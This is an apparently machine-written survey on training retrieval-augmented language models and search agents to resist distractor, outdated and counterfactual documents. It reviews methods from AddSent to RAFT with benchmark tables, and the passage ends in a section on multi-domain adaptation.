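# Training retrieval-augmented language models to resist misleading documents

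## Background: retrieval, misleading documents and training

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents, and a language model receives them along with the question it has to answer. This gives the model access to facts that were missing from its training data or have changed since. However, the search step picks documents that resemble the question, and these may not support the right answer. Since 2017, researchers have tried to train models to cope with this, mostly by deliberately adding misleading text to the training examples.

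A RAG system has two parts, a retriever and a generator. In the common "dense" design, the retriever is a neural network that turns the question and every document in the collection into vectors (lists of numbers). It scores each document by the dot product of the document's vector and the question's vector, then passes the few highest-scoring documents to the generator. The generator is a language model prompted with an instruction, those documents and the question.

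*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about who owned the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in Star Wars, before Han Solo. One Wikipedia passage includes the fact that Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game. It is the gold document, the one with the evidence for the correct answer. The retriever may also return a passage about thieves taking the ship from Solo and another about its many changes of owner. These are distractors, documents that do not support the correct answer but may draw the model away from it. With all three passages in the prompt, Llama 2 answered "Han Solo". It made the same mistake with the gold document alone.

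That system searches only once. A search agent is a language model that decides what to search for, when to search again and when to answer. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the model writes some reasoning and then a query between two markers. The software runs the query, adds the results to the text and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches its search limit. An agent's queries therefore determine what it reads. An agent that began by searching for the theft of the Millennium Falcon would get pages about thieves, and might never find any about the card game. The full record of reasoning, queries, documents and answer is called a trajectory.

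So an agent can go wrong at more points than a one-shot system. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sort failures by stage: the query is flawed, a sound query brings back no page with the answer, or the model has the evidence but answers wrongly. To diagnose the last case, they rerun the model on the gold documents alone. If it succeeds, they add the other documents back, and if it fails again, they count the failure as distraction. On 144 questions about fast-changing facts, the best system they tested, GPT-5.4 with web search, answered 70.1% correctly. GPT-5.4 and the runner-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro, erred most often in reasoning after retrieval, mostly because of distraction.

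### Kinds of misleading document

An on-topic document without the answer is more dangerous than a random document, which has no connection with the question. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" and a true sentence giving the birth date of his eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln. Researchers often use "hard negative", a term from the training of retrievers, for a distractor that comes this close to what the question asks for.

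Other documents mislead because they are out of date or concern a nearly identical item. Hu and colleagues illustrate both with the record for Album of the Year wins. A page from before February 2024 lists Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied with four wins, which was correct at the time. A page from 2026 lists Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins, which is correct now but answers a narrower question. A manual for the wrong version of a product, or an annual report for the wrong year, misleads in the same way.

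Incomplete evidence is harder to spot, because nothing in it conflicts with the truth. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country Ali lives in when the only evidence is that Ali lives in Paris, which could be Paris, Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille this weekend, the answer is almost certainly France. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even a wrong one, so a false document can be sufficient.

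The last kind of misleading document is the false document. Hu and colleagues made some by putting new publication dates on old pages, and others by having a language model swap a name in gold documents. In one of the edited documents, for example, the record holder became John Hanes, with six wins. A document rewritten to state a wrong answer is called a counterfactual document.

Only the false documents among these kinds contain untrue statements, so a model that could detect every false statement would still be misled by the document about Lincoln's son. To reject that one, it has to check whether the document fits the question. Training sets increasingly mix these kinds. For example, RAGShaper, a January 2026 system for training search agents, uses near-duplicates with wrong metadata, false shortcuts, fragmented answers and falsehoods framed as opinion.

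The kind of distractor matters much more than the amount. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini different mixtures of documents in contexts of roughly equal length. It scored 70.8% with gold documents alone and 64.6% with outdated distractors added. Mixing in pages of the wrong scope lowered its score to 55.6%. With false documents as well, it scored 43.1% when it could see the web addresses and 34.0% when it could not.

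### The dispute over random documents

Random documents should be harmless, and *The Power of Noise* claimed that adding them could even improve accuracy, by up to 35%. Cuconasu and colleagues tested four small models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. They placed the gold document, which contains the answer, directly before the question and put random passages in front of it. MPT's accuracy rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages. Llama 2's fell from 56.4% to 48.6% with one, then rose to 58.6% with fourteen. Falcon did worse with any number of random passages, and Llama 2 also lost accuracy when the gold document was placed farthest from the question.

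The 35% figure comes from a more realistic setup, in which the model saw whatever the retriever found, whether or not that included the gold document. Llama 2 scored 18.7% with four retrieved passages and 25.3% when fifteen random ones were added. Because the starting score was low, this large relative gain amounts to less than seven percentage points. Adding Reddit passages or strings of random words also helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suspected that a short prompt makes the model's attention too concentrated, since random documents tripled the entropy (the spread) of its attention scores, but they left the explanation open.

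Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, largely reproduced the original results, then changed the settings. The original prompt included instructions to answer in at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) and to write "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. The software cut off every output at 15 tokens and supplied the prompt as raw text, without the chat format that chat models learn in training. Mazuryk and colleagues applied the chat format, raised the output limit to 100 tokens and removed both instructions. The table gives their accuracy, in per cent, when the gold document was next to the question.

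| Model | Original prompt, gold alone | Original prompt, 14 random added | Relaxed settings, gold alone | Relaxed settings, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

Under the relaxed settings, no model benefits from noise. Llama 3's large improvement under the original prompt was an artefact, because 73.6% of its outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores, instead of answers. More generally, the old settings produced truncated answers and needless refusals, which affected the gold-only condition most. Adding documents made these failures rarer, so noise appeared to help.

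The gain from adding random documents disappeared only when all the settings were relaxed. With the chat format and 100 tokens but the old instruction, Llama 2 still improved from 54.7% to 68.9%. With a softer prompt that let the model reply that it was unsure, Qwen2.5 still gained slightly, from 76.1% to 78.4%. The original study had compressed its models to 4-bit numbers. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that this was not the main cause of the gain, but it may matter more than they allow. Although their figures for MPT support their conclusion, Llama 2's gain is absent from their full-precision runs with the original prompt. They also relaxed the settings only for prompts with a guaranteed gold document. They repeated the setup behind the 35% figure only in its original form, so it is not yet known whether that gain survives a modern prompt.

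Results from newer models give little reason to expect that it would. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 270 questions about long documents. GPT-5-mini scored 76.3% with the source document alone, 74.8% with four random documents added and 70.7% with four hard negatives added. The random documents seem to have had little effect, while the hard negatives, which were on-topic, did modest harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash, however, did slightly better with four hard negatives than with four random documents.

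The episode matters for training because fine-tuning on noisy documents also changes the length and form of a model's answers, and a higher score afterwards may come from those changes alone.

### Training methods and scores

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model to reproduce example outputs. To teach the model to resist distractors, researchers pair prompts containing distractors with the correct answer or, for an agent, with a whole trajectory that ends in the correct answer.

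In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final answer. Jin and colleagues gave Search-R1 a reward of 1 when its answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Choosing a good query or rejecting a false page was therefore rewarded only when the final answer was correct. They also left the retrieved text out of the training update, so the model learned only from words it had written.

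Exact match (EM) and F1 are the usual ways to compare an answer with the reference. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test with more than 100,000 questions, defined both. Both ignore punctuation and articles. EM requires the answer to be otherwise identical to the reference, while F1 gives credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the answer is "movement of the monsoon trough". EM is 0. Without the article, two of the answer's four words match, so P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. Human readers scored 77.0% on EM and 86.8% on F1 on *SQuAD*, and the gap came mostly from inessential words like these. Some researchers also use F1 as the training reward, as in *ReSearch* (2025).

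Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence is missing or insufficient. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) treats it as a permitted final output alongside all the possible answers. An exact-match reward discourages abstention because, on an answerable question, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, while a guess may be correct and earn a reward. *EchoSpec* (2026) addresses this problem.

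Rewarding abstention can also reduce the number of correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that large models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient, yet leading models answered correctly in 35–62% of such cases. When they fine-tuned a Mistral model with information about sufficiency, it abstained more and gave fewer correct answers. An experiment that reports only the abstention rate can make more abstaining look like an improvement, and one that reports only the rate of correct answers can do the same for more answering.

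### What to ask of each experiment

A careful reader can recognize a page for the wrong year by the year it gives. But a gold document with one name swapped may contain no clue, and if the only other evidence is the original, the reader has no grounds for choosing between them. Training on such pairs can teach a model to trust its memory or to pick up some accidental mark of the forgeries, but not to weigh evidence. Hu and colleagues had two people check 30 of their questions, and the distractors did not hide the right answer in any of them. The models relied heavily on source labels. Swapping the source names of true and false documents, with the text unchanged, lowered their scores by 23.6 percentage points.

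Measuring the effect of distractors requires a comparison in which little else changes. Luo and colleagues drew their random documents from the hard negatives of other questions, so the random documents matched the distractors in origin and length and differed mainly in topic. A training study can do the equivalent by using a second model trained on the same questions and a similar amount of text, without the misleading documents. A comparison with the untrained model mixes the effect of the distractors with the effects of extra training and a tidier answer format.

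Finally, the meaning of a test result depends on where the test's noise came from. Same-type noise consists of distractors made by the method that produced the training set, while new-type noise arises in some other way. A model may improve on same-type noise only by learning a trick. For example, Hu and colleagues found that nearly all the distractors in two earlier benchmarks were older than the gold documents, so a model could succeed by always choosing the newest page. That habit fails when a newer page answers a slightly different question. Amiraz and colleagues describe a trade-off in building training sets: retrieved distractors are closer to what a model will meet in use, but synthetic ones may prepare it for types that rarely turn up.

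Real search results mix good and bad documents in ways that controlled prompts do not. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten results for over 60% of queries, and better retrievers brought in more harmful ones. In controlled prompts, moving the relevant passage changed accuracy by up to five percentage points. With real search results, arranging passages to exploit that effect did no better than shuffling them, because the favoured positions went to strong distractors as often as to useful passages.

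## Planted sentences and paragraphs in reading tests, 2017 to 2019

The early experiments on misleading text used reading tests. A small neural network, called a reader, received a question with a fixed passage and marked the words in the passage that answered it. Unlike a retrieval-augmented language model, a reader could not search for better evidence. This simple setup let researchers add one misleading sentence and leave everything else unchanged. It also made it easier to see what a reader had learned from training on such sentences, which was often not what the researchers had hoped.

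### How AddSent writes a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, asked whether the leading models on SQuAD understood its Wikipedia passages or mostly matched words. Their procedure, AddSent, appends to the passage a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. They illustrate its four steps with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

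1. AddSent changes the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from a dictionary database, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". The new question is about something else, so an answer to it should not contradict the true answer to the old one.
2. It picks a wrong answer of the same type as the true one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, such as people and places, and chose one fake answer for each by hand. In this case the fake answer is "Central Park".
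3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written grammar rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the true answer.

AddSent then tries every surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder variant, AddOneSent, picks a version at random.

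Jia and Liang ran AddSent against sixteen published models on 1,000 SQuAD questions, and the average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. For four of the models, they also examined the questions that each had answered exactly right without the planted sentence. When a model got one of these questions wrong after the sentence was added, its new answer came from that sentence 96.6% of the time.

People did much better, although their score also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%. Most of that drop comes from the scoring. AddSent counts the worst result over up to five versions of a question, so one mistake loses the point. With AddOneSent, people scored 89.2%. The planted sentences almost never answered the question. Among 100 failures by one model, Jia and Liang found only one in which the planted sentence could pass for an answer, because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

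The pattern of failures suggests that the models relied on word matching. Changing one word in a long question produces a planted sentence that still looks very similar to the question, while the same change to a short question removes much of the resemblance. Of the questions that one model continued to get right, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it now got wrong. Better models reduced the problem, but Jia (2020), in *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, reports that a leading model of that time still dropped from 92% to 61%.

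### What the model learned from retraining

Jia and Liang tried training on sentences like these as a remedy. They generated one for each SQuAD training example, leaving out the crowd workers because of the cost. They then trained a reader called BiDAF from scratch on both the original and altered examples, and a second copy on the original examples alone for comparison.

The retrained model scored 70.4% on AddSent, against 34.8% for the copy that had never seen a planted sentence. On ordinary passages the two scored almost the same (75.1% and 75.8%). Jia and Liang then made a modified test, AddSentMod, which put the planted sentence at the beginning of the passage instead of the end and took the fake answers from a new list, so that a made-up person was "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". These superficial changes should have had little effect on a model that had learned to compare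 each sentence carefully with the question, but the retrained model scored 39.2%, against 34.3% for the other copy.

Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. It probably did not ignore the last sentence in every passage, because some of those sentences contain the true answer and its score on ordinary passages barely changed. It seems more likely to have relied on both position and wording.

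Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, measured the two effects separately. They trained a stronger reader with planted sentences in 20% of its training examples. One version trained on AddSent sentences, and another on AddSentDiverse, a more varied set in which the planted sentence could appear anywhere in the passage and the fake answer could be any SQuAD answer of the right type. The table gives F1 in per cent.

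| Training data | Ordinary passages | AddSent (at the end) | Moved to the start | Random position | AddSentMod (at the start, new fake answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Moving the planted sentence to the start lowered the score of the model trained on AddSent by almost 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another five. The model had therefore learned mainly the sentence's position. When Wang and Bansal trained a model with the planted sentence always at the start, it had the opposite weakness, scoring 79.8% with the sentence at the start and 60.2% with it at the end.

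If all the planted text in a training set shares a mark that genuine text lacks, such as a fixed position or a stock phrase, the model can learn the mark, which will raise its score on noise of the same type whether or not its reading comprehension improves. Wang and Bansal removed two such marks by varying the position and the answers. Matching true and false claims, as in *EchoSpec*, is another way to address the problem.

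AddSentDiverse was a real advance, but its even scores cover only one kind of distractor. Every planted sentence in the table is an altered question turned into a statement. The model handled new positions and new fake answers because its training had varied both. Wang and Bansal did not test it on other kinds of distractor, such as a true sentence on the same topic.

Wang and Bansal found that some of the remaining difficulty lay in the model. Word vectors of that period often gave antonyms similar values, which made "domestic" and "foreign" hard to tell apart. They therefore added a signal showing whether each word in the question had a synonym or an antonym in the passage, and whether each word in the passage had one in the question. With ordinary training, this raised the AddSent score only from 42.5% to 44.6%, probably because ordinary SQuAD has few examples in which an antonym changes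 the answer. With AddSentDiverse training, the score rose from 77.0% to 78.9%, and the model regained nearly all the points it had lost on ordinary passages.

Models can quickly learn a mark that identifies planted text. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took reading models already trained on SQuAD and briefly trained them on AddSent examples. Just 400 examples closed over 60% of BiDAF's gap between the ordinary test and AddSent. Liu and colleagues explain the result as the model learning a rule about last sentences. That takes far fewer examples than learning to read carefully. Performance on ordinary SQuAD fell by 7%, a loss Jia and Liang had almost entirely avoided by also training on the original examples.

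A high AddSent score is still hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) trained ELECTRA-base, a newer reader, on a mixture with 20% AddSent examples and raised its exact match on AddSent from 68.9% to 88.4%. They did not test it on AddSentMod or move the added sentence, so the model may have become better at reading comprehension or learned the same shortcut as BiDAF.

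### Two-step questions that need only one step

A single planted sentence is a fairly crude distractor. The next experiment used whole paragraphs, with questions meant to require more than finding the right sentence. HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, each written to combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. In the version used here, the reader gets the two paragraphs containing those facts, called gold paragraphs, and eight distractors that share words with the question. The question writers never saw the distractors, so nothing guaranteed that both gold paragraphs would be necessary.

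Questions meant to require linking two facts can often be answered without linking them. One question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. The reader is supposed to find out that the father is Peter Schmeichel, then look up the award. But only one paragraph mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a reader can match those words and copy "World's Best Goalkeeper" without knowing who the father is. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, checked 50 questions of this type and found such a shortcut in 26.

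The AddDoc procedure breaks the shortcut by adding documents that match the question's words equally well but lead to a wrong answer. It makes them from the gold document that contains the answer. One example question is about where the company that once employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer has its headquarters. According to one gold document, Warrier worked at Tata Consultancy Services, and according to the other, the company has its headquarters in Mumbai. AddDoc copies the second document and changes "Mumbai" to "Delhi".

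On its own, that copy would give Tata two contradictory headquarters, so AddDoc also replaces the company's name with a random article title, in this case "Valencia Street Circuit". The planted document now describes a different company, based in Delhi, for which Warrier never worked. A model that just looks for a headquarters finds two cities, and it needs to identify Warrier's employer to tell which is right. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples and found no planted document that contradicted the true answer.

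They also tried to prevent the problem that had arisen with AddSent. A planted document's random title would appear nowhere else among the ten paragraphs, so a model could learn to reject any document whose title the others don't mention. For each planted document, they therefore added a genuine one that mentions the same title. Models trained without these added documents did just as well on the test that included them, so they had apparently not been relying on isolated titles.

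For training, Jiang and Bansal added 40% of the altered examples to the regular training set. They compared a standard reader with a "two-step" reader that can focus on a different part of the question at each step. They also trained a version of each to identify the evidence sentences. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent, with four planted documents for each gold document that contains the answer.

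| Reader | Regular training, regular test | Regular training, planted documents | Adversarial training, regular test | Adversarial training, planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.3 | 26.7 | 41.6 | 37.7 |
| Standard, with evidence labels | 43.1 | 34.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Two-step | 47.7 | 34.7 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-step, with evidence labels | 46.4 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 46.9 |

Adversarial training reversed much of the drop in score that the planted documents had caused, and changed the regular score by at most two points in either direction. With evidence labels, the gap between the two tests almost disappeared. This fits the idea that a model is less likely to rely on a shortcut if its training also rewards finding the facts behind the answer.

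It is less clear whether the readers had learned to take both steps. Jiang and Bansal tried putting the planted documents first, which made almost no difference, and doubling their number, which lowered scores by one to four points. But AddDoc generated all of these documents too. Each one is a copy of a gold document under a title that usually does not suit it. In one, a motor-racing circuit provides IT services, which looks wrong even to someone who has never heard of Warrier. None of the tests rules out that a model could learn to notice this mismatch instead of taking both steps.

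In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested a reader that processes each paragraph separately, so it cannot carry out the intended reasoning across paragraphs. It still scored 67.1% F1 on HotpotQA. When they replaced the distractors with real Wikipedia paragraphs that the reader rated as most likely to contain the answer, its score fell to 46.8%. Retraining with distractors chosen in the same way raised it to 60.1%. A model can therefore recover most of its score on harder distractors without learning to connect documents. The retrained reader's score on the original distractors fell from 67.1% to 59.1%, so it had adapted to one selection of paragraphs at the expense of another.

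### The same tests on larger models

AddDoc's planted documents no longer mislead large language models. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) tested three models on 2,000 AddDoc examples, with a few worked examples in the prompt and no special training. Llama-2-70B scored 53.9% F1 on the original questions and 54.6% with the planted documents. Mixtral scored 58.0% on both.

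Bhuiya and colleagues then wrote distractors that form a complete false chain of facts. One question asks how many people fit in the arena where the ice hockey team the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. The researchers changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two matching paragraphs. One places the team's playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the other gives that arena's capacity as 4,500. Neither contradicts the gold documents, but together they lead anyone who misses the word "home" to a wrong answer. RAGShaper's false shortcuts also interfere with chains of facts, but they do so by asserting or denying a direct link that skips the middle step.

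Four paragraphs of this kind cut GPT-3.5's F1 from 78.5% to 43.1% and GPT-4's by 14 points. These models had not been trained against distractors, so the result is little evidence about whether such training transfers. It does show that a model can be unaffected by one method of constructing misleading documents and still be badly misled by another. Llama-2 and Mixtral lost more when the false paragraphs formed a chain than when they were unconnected. A smaller reader trained on HotpotQA showed the opposite pattern, as one would expect if it was still matching words.

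## Distractors taken from real search results: RetRobust and RAFT

Planted sentences and paragraphs often carried traces of how researchers had made them, which models could learn to recognize. Distractors from search engines avoid this problem because they are real pages that don't answer the question. RetRobust (2023) and RAFT (2024) were two early methods for training language models on such pages. Both used Llama 2 models, which are long out of date, but researchers still reuse and test the methods.

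### RetRobust: good and bad results in equal parts

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, give the example of a question about who plays Jason on the soap opera General Hospital. Llama-2-13B correctly named Steve Burton when it had no documents, but answered incorrectly when the prompt included a search result about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett. The researchers wanted relevant passages to improve the model's answers and irrelevant ones to leave them no worse than they would be without a passage.

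Each training example consisted of a question, one passage and the correct answer. The passage came, with equal probability, from one of three sources:

- the top Google result for the question
- the lowest result that the search service returned, at about rank nine on average
- a random passage, meaning the top result for a different question

The correct answer was the same in every case, so neither always copying from the passage nor always ignoring it would work.

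Multi-step questions needed more preparation because the model had to split them into smaller questions and search for each one. GPT-3 wrote worked examples of this process without seeing any documents. Yoran and colleagues kept an example if it contained the known intermediate answers. For a dataset without those answers, they kept an example if five separate attempts all reached the correct final answer. They then attached passages from the three sources to the steps.

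The training sets were very small, with 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, 500 from 2WikiMQA (explicit multi-step questions) and 414 from StrategyQA (yes/no questions with unstated steps). Training took at most three and a half hours on a single GPU. For comparison, the researchers trained one model without passages and another with only the top results. The table gives F1 for 2WikiMQA and exact match for the others, in per cent.

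| Questions | Passage in the test | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| | Low-ranked | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| | Random | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA | Top result | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| | Low-ranked | 40.8 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| | Random | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA | Top result | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
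| | Low-ranked | 66.6 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| | Random | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

Training on the mix achieved the second goal. A model trained and tested without passages scored 34.1%, 42.2% and 69.8% on the three sets, and the model trained on the mix scored within a percentage point of each when tested with random passages.

However, training on deliberately bad passages helped mainly when the model was given completely unrelated text, which a working search engine seldom ranks first. Compared with training on top results alone, the mix added an average of 0.2 points when the model was tested with top results, 0.4 with low-ranked ones and 3.2 with random ones. Top results are often imperfect, so training on them probably already included some realistic distractors.

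Yoran and colleagues also compared their 13B model with a 70B Llama 2 that had not been fine-tuned. Given the top search results, the 13B model scored 45.7% on Natural Questions and the best version of the 70B model scored 42.4%. But the 13B model trained without passages scored 42.8%, so training on the questions alone was enough to match the larger model. With random passages, the 70B model did better, scoring up to 38.2% against 33.8%.

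The benefit carried over only partly to new kinds of question. The researchers trained a model on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA and tested it on Bamboogle, a set of about 120 multi-step questions. With random passages it scored 43.6%, against 29.8% for a model trained without passages. With top results it scored 64.7%, but an untrained model with several worked examples in its prompt scored 68.0%. On Fermi, a set of estimation problems, the model trained on the mix scored two points lower than the one trained without passages when both were given top results. These tests used new questions, but their noise came from the same sources as in training.

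### What a filter throws away

Yoran and colleagues also tried a filter that doesn't require training the language model. The model answers twice, once with the passage and once without it. A much smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then checks whether the passage supports the first answer. If it doesn't, the system uses the second. For a multi-step question, every step has to pass the check.

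The filter protected well against random passages. On 2WikiMQA, an untrained Llama 2 scored 32.0% without search and 27.0% with random passages, and the filter brought it back to 32.0%. But with top search results, the filter lowered the score from 56.0% to 39.9%, removing two-thirds of the gain from searching. The loss was smaller on Natural Questions, from 41.0% to 38.4%. On StrategyQA, where searching had lowered the score, the filter reversed the drop.

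To see why the checker rejected useful passages, the researchers read cases in which it found little support in a passage that had led to a correct answer. The checker was wrong in about half of them. In at least a third of the rest, the answer did not follow directly from the passage, which suggests that the model had combined the passage with its own knowledge. A filter that keeps only passages that prove the answer will therefore discard some that help.

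Training largely prevented this loss. With top results, the model trained on the mix gained about 25 points on 2WikiMQA over a trained model without search, and with random passages it lost less than one point.

### Later tests of the mix

Two later experiments also suggest that the choice of bad passages matters less than RetRobust's name implies. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, trained models on passages chosen in different ways, then tested them on four question sets using the top five results from an ordinary retriever. The table shows average exact-match scores as percentages.

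| Passages in training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| Gold document where available | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| Top result | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| Any retrieved passage, at random | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| RetRobust's mix | 40.7 | 47.8 |
| Passages retrieved for other questions | 39.8 | 45.9 |

The plain top result was the best choice for both models. Training on passages about other questions still raised Llama 3's score by 11 points, although those passages could hardly have taught it to find the answer in a document. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from practice at the task, including the expected form of answer. Ding and colleagues conclude that elaborate training against noise is less useful for stronger models. They tested with ordinary search results, though, so their results don't show whether the mix still helps when a search fails completely.

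*OpenDecoder* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar mix and also fed the retriever's relevance scores into the model's attention calculation. Each training prompt had the five best documents, three lower-ranked ones and two irrelevant ones, in shuffled order. On a test with the same mix, shuffling the documents during training raised F1 by 1.3 to 8.1 points, depending on the question set. Adding the lower-ranked and irrelevant documents raised it by only another 0.3 to 0.8. As with AddSent, much of the model's weakness came from relying on position.

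### RAFT: training for a known collection

Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) had a narrower aim in *RAFT*, which was to prepare a model for questions about one fixed collection, such as a company's documents or the manuals for a software library. They compare this to studying for an open-book exam. Training with the documents at hand should help the model learn both the subject and how to find information in the documents.

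A RAFT example has a question Q, a gold document D\*, several distractors D₁ to Dₖ and a written-out answer A\*. The gold document is present in a share P of the examples and missing from the rest:

- P of the examples: Q + D\* + D₁ + … + Dₖ → A\*
- 1 − P of the examples: Q + D₁ + … + Dₖ → A\*

The target answer is A\* in both cases. Zhang and colleagues left out some gold documents to make the model memorise answers. That is reasonable when the collection is fixed and the model will face questions about it again. It is risky for open-ended search, because the model learns to answer confidently instead of abstaining when the evidence is missing.

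GPT-4 wrote the reasoning in the answers. In one example, the question is which city has the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. One document connects the family with The Oberoi Group, and another gives the group's head office as Delhi. A distractor describes a hotel in Jakarta. The target answer quotes the two useful documents word for word between special markers, explains how they connect, and ends with "Delhi". Unlike the single word "Delhi", the quotations show the model which documents matter.

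Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on five collections and compared RAFT with ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers without documents. The collections were HotpotQA, PubMed, which has medical questions, and three sets of coding tasks that each involve calling a particular software library. Scores are percentages.

| Collection | Ordinary fine-tuning, no documents in the test | Ordinary fine-tuning, documents in the test | RAFT without written reasoning | RAFT |
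|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 59.7 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| HotpotQA | 6.4 | 4.4 | 25.6 | 35.3 |
| HuggingFace | 61.1 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 74.0 |
| Torch Hub | 84.9 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 86.6 | 60.3 | 83.2 | 86.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left the model poor at using documents, and giving it documents lowered its score on four of the five collections. RAFT largely fixed this. But without the written reasoning, RAFT did worse than the better version of ordinary fine-tuning on PubMed, HuggingFace and TensorFlow Hub, so much of its advantage came from the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did not add the same reasoning to ordinary fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results how much the distractors contributed. The baseline scores on HotpotQA were also so low that the form of the answers may explain part of RAFT's large gain there.

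They also varied the number of distractors in training, while always testing on the top three retrieved documents. The best number was three for Natural Questions, two for TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions) and one for HotpotQA. Training on the gold document alone often gave worse results, and the performance of models trained with distractors varied less with the number of test documents. The main experiments used four distractors, more than the best number for any of these sets. The best share of examples with a gold document also varied, from 40% to 100%, so both settings have to be tuned for each collection.

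*Revisiting Robust RAG* supports the warning about gold documents, since models trained on them scored lower than models trained on top results. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) reports that models tuned on retrieved passages held their accuracy better than ordinary chat models as the number of passages grew.

### Moving to other domains

RAFT was tested on the same collections it was trained on. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on general questions and tested them on 13 other domains, including biomedical research, finance, hobby forums, film plots, university course outlines and technical support. The training set had about 450,000 questions, each with five retrieved documents and usually a very short reference answer. Another language model judged the answers. The table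 gives average scores out of 1 before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | General | Biomedical | Web search | Context-critical | Long-form | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, before | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, after | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
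| Mistral 7B, before | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B, after | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

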